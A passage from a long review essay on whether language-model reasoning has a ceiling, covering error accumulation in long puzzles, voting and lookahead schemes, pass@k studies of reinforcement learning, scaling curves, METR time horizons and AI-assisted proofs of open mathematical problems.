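A similar decay appears in newer models on a different task. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 instructions at a time. The average success rate was 72% for one instruction, and each further instruction multiplied it by about 0.92. GPT-5.5 did best at every number of instructions. The shape of the curve varied much less across models than its steepness. With each added instruction, the slowest-decaying model kept 98% of its performance and the fastest kept only 72%.

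Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make the strongest claim of this group. They argue that the error rate rises with every step because attention is spread over more and more text, and they attribute this to the design of the transformer. In their main task, the model must put a row of up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. They define a model's horizon as the number of required steps at which accuracy falls to 50%. Across 12 models, it lay between 19 and 31 steps.

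For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The probability of completing d steps without an error is then at most exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²), which is 78% for 10 steps, 51% for 22 and 35% for 30. Measured accuracy was 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30. A constant 2% error rate would give 55% at 30 steps, so the rising rate is needed to match the measured accuracy. However, the curve fits partly because they estimated its parameters from the same data.

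The case for an architectural limit is much weaker than the case for the curve:

- Their theorem about how much information attention can carry gives a bound so high that, as they say themselves, it doesn't restrict any model on these tasks.
- The spreading of attention that they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the remainder to a loss of attention on key tokens, which they didn't measure.
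- The horizon was 19 or 20 steps for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and 28 for those with 70 or 72 billion. A limit that recedes as models grow is at least not a fixed one.
- The longest horizon belonged to o3-mini, which beat the larger o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues put this down to how it reasons, which depends on training. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so their true horizons may be longer.

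The range of 19 to 31 steps also does not apply to other puzzles. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in a row on the Tower of Hanoi. The swapping puzzle requires the model to find a solution as well as carry it out, so some failures may occur because the model did not find one.

On problems of more than 20 steps, models scored 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with a program that finds the exact answer. The higher scores mostly measure how well a model can pass the problem to the program and copy back the result. Using the program makes practical sense, but the comparison doesn't explain why models fail without it.

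### A million moves without an error

If errors build up over a long text, a system should be able to avoid them by keeping each text short. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Tower of Hanoi. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt.

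Even a very low error rate would ruin a million moves, so the system also takes a vote on each one. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. A run of a million moves would then succeed 99.9% of the time, while without voting it would practically never succeed. The lead the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move. The system also discards unusually long or badly formatted replies, because they are wrong more often.

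Using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't use extended reasoning, the system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Much stronger models had failed with eight disks in the Apple study. Since even a small model can nearly always work out a single move, those models failed because they couldn't stay accurate over a long text.

But people supplied the strategy and decided what counts as one step, and ordinary software passed the position from one model call to the next. Few practical tasks divide so neatly into steps.

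Voting also relies on errors being independent. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on 10,000 random steps of the Tower of Hanoi, no step went wrong both times. By contrast, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that most steps in checker jumping are easy, but at a few positions a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time. At those positions, more voting makes the right answer less likely to win. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it 2% of the time.

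Pushkin and Abbé address this by having the model look ahead. When its answers for the next move disagree, the system prompts it for eight moves at once, starting from the current position and from the one before, and discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. It then chooses the next move by a vote among the remaining sequences. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move often leads to an obvious problem a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

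With 13 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes 195 moves. Using voting on single steps, o4-mini never fully solved it, but with lookahead it did so in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort and with voting alone, succeeded in 20% of runs with 13 checkers per side, 100% with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. With lookahead, it succeeded in every run with up to 16 checkers per side and in 80% of runs with 17.

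A ceiling on complexity can't explain the pattern seen with voting alone, because a model that had reached its ceiling at size 15 wouldn't recover at size 16. The score depends on whether a puzzle of a given size happens to include a position the model consistently gets wrong. These positions differ from model to model, so they aren't a property of the puzzle.

### Newer models, and what more training might do

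Accuracy still falls in newer models as puzzles get larger. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on nine puzzles, among them Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of the four puzzles Apple used. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and dropped sharply beyond a size that depended on the task, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

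The researchers had proposed in advance that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow, and that an abrupt drop would point to brittle shortcuts. That test can't distinguish the two. Errors compound from move to move, as their paper notes, which already produces an abrupt drop when each added disk doubles the number of moves. The most recent models in these puzzle studies date from about the end of 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are probably out of date.

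Accumulating errors don't explain every failure either. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but in river crossing it managed only about four correct moves, too few for much error to accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. This fits Chollet's view that familiarity matters more than complexity.

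If unfamiliarity is the problem, more training might solve it, but nearly all of these experiments test models without changing their weights. Two of them trained models further, with very different results. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions to their swapping puzzle, and accuracy on the longer problems rose by only 0.9 percentage points. They take this as support for an architectural ceiling, but concede that distinguishing a lack of capacity from a lack of examples would require larger models and more data. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on solutions without complaints about length, which reduced how often it gave up by more than half.

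Both were light adjustments to a finished model, so they don't come close to showing what a large model could do after extensive training on long puzzles. The puzzles are a good measure of how reliably an existing model carries out a long procedure in a single answer. That reliability has changed with the prompt, the size of the model and the way the system divides up the work.

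## Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

Light further training did little for long puzzles, but developers now train their models far more through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which greatly raises scores on mathematics and programming tests. This training may teach models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, or it may only make them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. If it only makes them more reliable, pretraining determines which problems a model can solve.

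### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test consists of two problems, A and B, and training changes a model's success rates like this:

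| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good on a single attempt, but it does worse with 256 attempts because it has almost stopped producing the solution to B.

Researchers don't know p for a real model, so they draw more than k samples and calculate the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain a correct one. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

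If training taught a model to solve new problems, pass@256 should rise, because the model would now solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. A rise in pass@1 without a rise in pass@256 suggests that the model just finds the same solutions more often.

### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models they were trained from overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. A smaller base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024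 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Over 450 training steps, pass@1 on problems held back from training rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. But this drop was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. When the team compared six training algorithms on the same problems, three ended slightly above the base model on pass@256 and three slightly below. The better-supported finding is that large gains in pass@1 came with almost no gain in pass@256.

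Later experiments found similar results. *What Broke & Why* reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model after ordinary training could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, and gained 5.4% that the base model couldn't. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, since a problem with a low success rate can appear solved in one test and unsolved in the next.

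Yue and colleagues also tested a model with 7 billion weights that had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The 7-billion-weight model beat its base model at every k, so the base model's boundary isn't a limit on what a network of that size can compute.

### Why failed attempts teach nothing

The most common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt in a group an advantage, a number that determines how much more or less probable training makes it. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and the group's rewards have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

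Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of attempts at a problem a zero-advantage group if they all succeed or all fail. A group is useful for training only if it contains both a success and a failure. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts is useful with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ. For groups of eight, that is 99% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 5%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Ordinary training therefore gets very little from problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones that would extend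 its range.

Sampling in groups can also make a model lose solutions it had. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with a common correct solution and a rare one. When a group of attempts includes only the common solution, training makes it more probable at the expense of the rare one, which another problem may need. If half of all attempts are correct and 2% use the rare solution, the paper's formula implies that a group provides a training signal but misses the rare solution 48% of the time with two attempts, 84% with eight and 52% with 32. The percentage is lower for groups of two because they often provide no signal, and for groups of 32 because they are more likely to include the rare solution.

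Plyusov and colleagues reduced the weight of problems that the model already solves often. With eight sampled answers per problem, this raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% under plain GRPO to 70.3%, without a teacher model or extra computation. The training recipe therefore causes at least part of the narrowing.

### Help at the boundary

Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing signal. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those that it never solved, or solved only after more than 32 attempts. They compare the latter group to the "edge of competence" that Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue emphasised in 2025. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems near the boundary. The team briefly trained the model on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a wider set of problems, and repeated the procedure three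 times.

They did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Mean pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 18 points for Llama 3.1 on MATH500 to a gain of 24 for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by 3.3 points.

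Some of the base scores are suspiciously low. One of the "base" models had already trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024 at k = 1. The test conditions may have led to scores below the models' actual ability, in which case part of the gain came from eliciting ability they already had. The study also didn't include a comparison model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't show how much the practice added.

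In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got a larger effect without a teacher. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed every problem at k = 128, and training with plain GRPO made no progress.

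The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. With this reward alone, the model wrote a few fully correct programs, but their share stayed below 1%. When the researchers went back to rewarding only fully correct programs, the share stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Even with partial credit, the model never produced a complete solution to a harder family of puzzles. Practising on an easier family first could also help, but only if it resembled the target. Practice on recognising repeated colour patterns led to near-complete success at finding a given sequence of colours, but practice on reading colours as binary numbers, a similarly difficult task, did not.

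Sun and colleagues also describe ProRL, a 2025 project in which Mingjie Liu and others continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. The longer training extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for why ProRL found gains where Yue and colleagues found losses. They trained a small network to recognise images, with some classes much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Training on the rare classes raised pass@k at first, but lowered it later as the network forgot the common ones. They found a similar trade-off in language models. Forgetting can cancel out the gains on hard problems in a field where the base model is already good, such as school mathematics, but the model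 has less to forget in an unfamiliar field.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning barely changed the models' internal representations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how models represent errors in arithmetic. This evidence covers typical training runs and doesn't rule out larger changes in longer ones.

### Combining skills the model already has

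A model may also build a new ability out of old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including longer chains than any in training. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data had none of these effects.

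In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that training on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that pass@k makes reinforcement learning look like mere reordering of the base model's answers only on tasks where the base model already does well.

Other teams found that models first needed training on combined problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning took models from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but it did not help when the earlier training contained no combined problems. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan's result. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the model stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions with reinforcement learning alone, because correct attempts were too rare for learning to start. After initial training on combined examples, it scored 40% to 48%,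 and reinforcement learning raised that to between 50% and 61%.

Results also depend on the kind of combination a problem requires. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single features, such as a rotating box or gravity, their model got 60% to 70% of some new combinations right, but its accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats forever.

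Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, which let them check every step it took. With the rules dff → b, ae → c and bc → a, for example, the string dffae becomes bae, then bc, then a. The pretraining data contained only single steps of this kind. The model then learned by reinforcement learning to reduce strings to a single symbol, with a reward only for the right final symbol.

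Each answer was limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. On the two hardest levels, which had 16 problems each, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on easier levels only, the model reliably solved problems at these two levels within 16 attempts. It had developed valid shortcuts, such as going from bae to a in one step, and reused them across problems.

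A comparison model that trained only on its own successful attempts improved faster at first, then levelled off and produced many invalid shortcuts. That method teaches the model to repeat every step of a successful attempt, including useless or invalid ones, while GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

This is good evidence that training can create a procedure the base model didn't use. But the base model might have solved the same problems one step at a time if it had been allowed to write more. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After training, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found before training, even in 1,024 attempts.

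### Lucky guesses and limited budgets

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A high pass@256 can therefore partly reflect lucky guesses, and a base model whose answers vary more may benefit more from them.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a very small sample, the base model had done so for five of six and the trained model for four of six. The base models also caught up with the trained models on programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the required tests. Luck probably inflates some scores, but it doesn't explain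 the overall pattern.

The number of attempts is a more serious problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. A problem labelled "unsolvable at k = 256" may therefore be one that the model would solve within a thousand attempts, or one that it would not solve in any feasible number of attempts. With unlimited attempts, however, a language model would eventually produce a correct proof of any provable theorem, because it gives practically every possible text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede this point, but reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, from 128 to 1,024.

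Whether a solution was "already in" the base model depends on how many attempts you allow. Pass@k also requires a checker that can pick out the correct answer, which a person with an unsolved problem often can't do. If training raises a model's success rate from one in ten thousand to one in two, that person can now solve the problem, even if the base model could already solve it in principle.

### Where the first success comes from

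In these experiments, reinforcement learning fails when the model gets no reward to learn from. Partial credit, easier versions of the problem and a teacher's solutions have each removed this obstacle in some cases. It is a limit of training, and the experiments don't identify a level of complexity at which reinforcement learning has to fail. The proofs about parity also show that the training method matters, since supervising the intermediate steps makes a task learnable that can't be learned from final answers alone.

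If a model learns from a teacher, we still have to explain where the teacher's ability came from. DeepSeek-R1 could teach smaller models because it had learned through reinforcement learning, starting from a large pretrained model. That pretrained model had learned from human writing, which contains solutions that people found over centuries, mostly by building on easier ones.

Some systems have learned without human examples, such as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017 that trained by playing against itself. An opponent of equal strength provides an ideal training signal, because the program wins about half its games however good it becomes. Mathematics problems don't get harder as the model improves, so someone has to supply a suitable series of them. In DELTA, the model found the solutions itself, but people wrote the test cases that gave it partial credit.

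A task could still be out of reach for this kind of training if it gives no credit for partial success and has no easier version that resembles it. Ciphers are designed to have both properties. For most other tasks, nobody can tell in advance whether a suitable series of steps exists, and a failed training run may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong steps.

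## What scale and time have changed on hard reasoning

Besides changing how they train models, developers have spent years making them larger, training them for longer and giving them more time to reason. If there is a ceiling, progress should eventually stop even as these increases continue.

### The floor in the scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's errors shrink as developers add weights and data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

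loss = floor + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For a single token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The formula gives the average loss over many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69, with A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

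For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the second term is 0.084 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.937. Making both the model and the data ten times as large takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.814. That halves the distance to the floor, and halving it again takes roughly another hundredfold increase in computation.

The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "She opened the envelope and found a", even someone with perfect English can't know whether the next word is "letter", "cheque" or "key". The floor is the average of this uncertainty over all the text. "3,418 + 2,967 =" has only one right continuation, so it adds almost nothing to the floor. A model that had reached the floor would still mispredict words like the one after "found a", but it would get sums right as often as they are right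 in the text.

Average loss is also a poor measure of progress on hard tasks. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, and the model's probability of writing it rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by 4.6, but the average falls by less than 0.00005, too little to see on a chart. Loss can therefore approach its floor while success on hard problems is still rising quickly. For the same reason, a steadily falling loss doesn't guarantee progress on any particular task.

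### Reinforcement-learning curves that level off

Curves for reinforcement learning look more like evidence of a ceiling, because they measure success on problems directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. They tested a model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 problems held back from training and fitted its success rate R to an S-shaped curve:

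R = R₀ + (P − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the computation spent and P is the plateau, which the curve approaches but never reaches. M is the computation that produces half the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, the model gets half the gain at M, 75% at three times M and 90% at nine times M.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the plateau depended on how they trained the model. One program generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the plateau from 52% to 61%. The batch size and the formula that turns rewards into weight updates also affected the plateau. Other choices, such as the order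 of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached it.

Model size also had a large effect. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model that uses 17 billion weights per token needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation to match the 8-billion-weight model, and then surpassed it.

Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so more computation meant repeating the same problems. The plateau therefore shows where one training recipe stops helping, which is useful to a developer choosing between recipes. It isn't a limit on what models can learn, because a rounding fix can move it by nine points.

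Many training runs are also too short to show whether there is a plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a formula in which success rises by the same amount each time computation doubles. Both fitted the measured results almost perfectly. The second formula has no plateau, but it must eventually fail because success can't exceed 100%. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, while those for programming and planning were less reliable.

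### Scores on hard tests

Developers change their recipes every few months, so results over time reflect everything they have tried, as well as larger models. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems whose hardest part is Tier 4. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects.

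| Test | Date | Best reported score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | version at launch |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | revised version, GPT-6 Astra |
| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 | 8% | full set |
| Humanity's Last Exam | November 2026 | 74.2% | with tools, Claude Fable 5.2 |

The FrontierMath figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Long Phan and colleagues reported the 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and Anthropic published the 74.2% when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

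Neither pair of scores is a perfectly fair comparison. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were low partly by design. Its latest score was achieved with tools, which raised it by an unknown amount. Epoch changed some FrontierMath problems between the two dates. But corrections and tools can't plausibly explain most of a rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

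Test scores can also level off because of errors in the test rather than limits in the models. In 2025 the research lab FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that conflicted with published research. A model that answered those questions correctly would be marked wrong. The test's makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

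### How long a task models can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a task's complexity by how long it takes people. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. The measure therefore reflects the number of dependent steps more than the amount of work.

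Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every five months. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By May 2026 the best estimate had reached 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still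 improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

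Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparently rapid progress on short tasks came from measuring difficulty in human time.

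METR's data also suggest that accumulating errors can't explain all the failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the only problem were a small chance of a slip at each step, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out something important about how hard it is for GPT-5.

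None of this can show how long the rise will last. METR has considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off, but the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the final level. A ceiling at a horizon of one month would fit the results so far about as well as one at a hundred years.

Much, but not all, of the growth comes from reasoning at greater length. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how well models solve mathematics problems when they must answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME contestant 3.5 minutes. This time horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the contestants' times, so the absolute figure is rough.

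*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the same model, with reasoning and tools, managed software tasks of about five hours. The two figures concern different kinds of task, so their ratio means little, but a gap that large fits the proofs about how much a transformer gains by writing out its steps. Tools, longer answers and surrounding software can't have caused the growth measured without reasoning, so the networks themselves must have become better at solving problems in one pass.

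Not all progress over time comes from scale, however. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Scaling a single training recipe could therefore have a ceiling that never shows up in the record, because developers keep changing the recipe.

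### Problems nobody had solved

High test scores leave some doubt about contamination. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, and Humanity's Last Exam is public. The answers to unsolved problems can't have been in anyone's training data, and AI systems solved several famous ones in 2026:

- **May.** An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.
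- **July.** Claude Fable had by then helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions.
- **September.** About 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science reported. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
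- **October.** OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, called the construction completely new.
- **November.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out.

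In three dimensions, the Jacobian conjecture was about rules that move every point (x, y, z) to a new place, with a polynomial for each new coordinate. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial rule can undo the first. The counterexample is a rule with a constant, nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place, so no rule can undo it.

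A computer algebra program can check both properties almost immediately, but finding such a rule is much harder. Three polynomials of degree 6 in three variables have 252 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹²⁰ candidates. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Something had to narrow down the search before automatic checking could make the result certain.

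The Riemann hypothesis needed a very long argument rather than a single example. Mathematicians proved a version of it long ago for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A classic argument there relies on multiplicity, which means that a function can equal zero several times over at the same point, but multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge's note, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), describes using a long chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain replaces one unit of multiplicity. Claude came up with the chain, working in a general setting that Alpöge chose.

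They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof had 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, using several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* by the blogger thezvi.

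A single wrong step would ruin the 76,000-line proof, but Lean rejects each faulty step, which keeps errors from accumulating. Voting on every move did the same for a small model over a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

Checking also makes a large search worthwhile, because one correct proof can be recognized among thousands of failed attempts. The Navier–Stokes agents ran for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. Using that much computation on one theorem makes the result weaker evidence about what a single model does in one attempt.

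Credit for the Navier–Stokes method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool couldn't have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the result is better evidence that the model can carry out a method than that it can invent one. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

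Someone who shares Chollet's view could reply that the ingredients were familiar. Theta lifts are in the literature, and the training data presumably include much of it. But human mathematicians work from the same literature, and none of them had found the chain. If combining known tools in a way no expert had thought of counts as familiar, then being limited to the familiar isn't much of a limit. Marcus could point out that Lean is conventional software, which makes these hybrid systems. That is true, but Lean can only reject bad steps, so it can't be the source of the good ones.

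These solutions put a lower bound on any ceiling, at least for systems with a checker and a great deal of computation. They don't show how often such systems succeed, because companies announce the problems they solve and rarely list their failures.

### Work without a quick check

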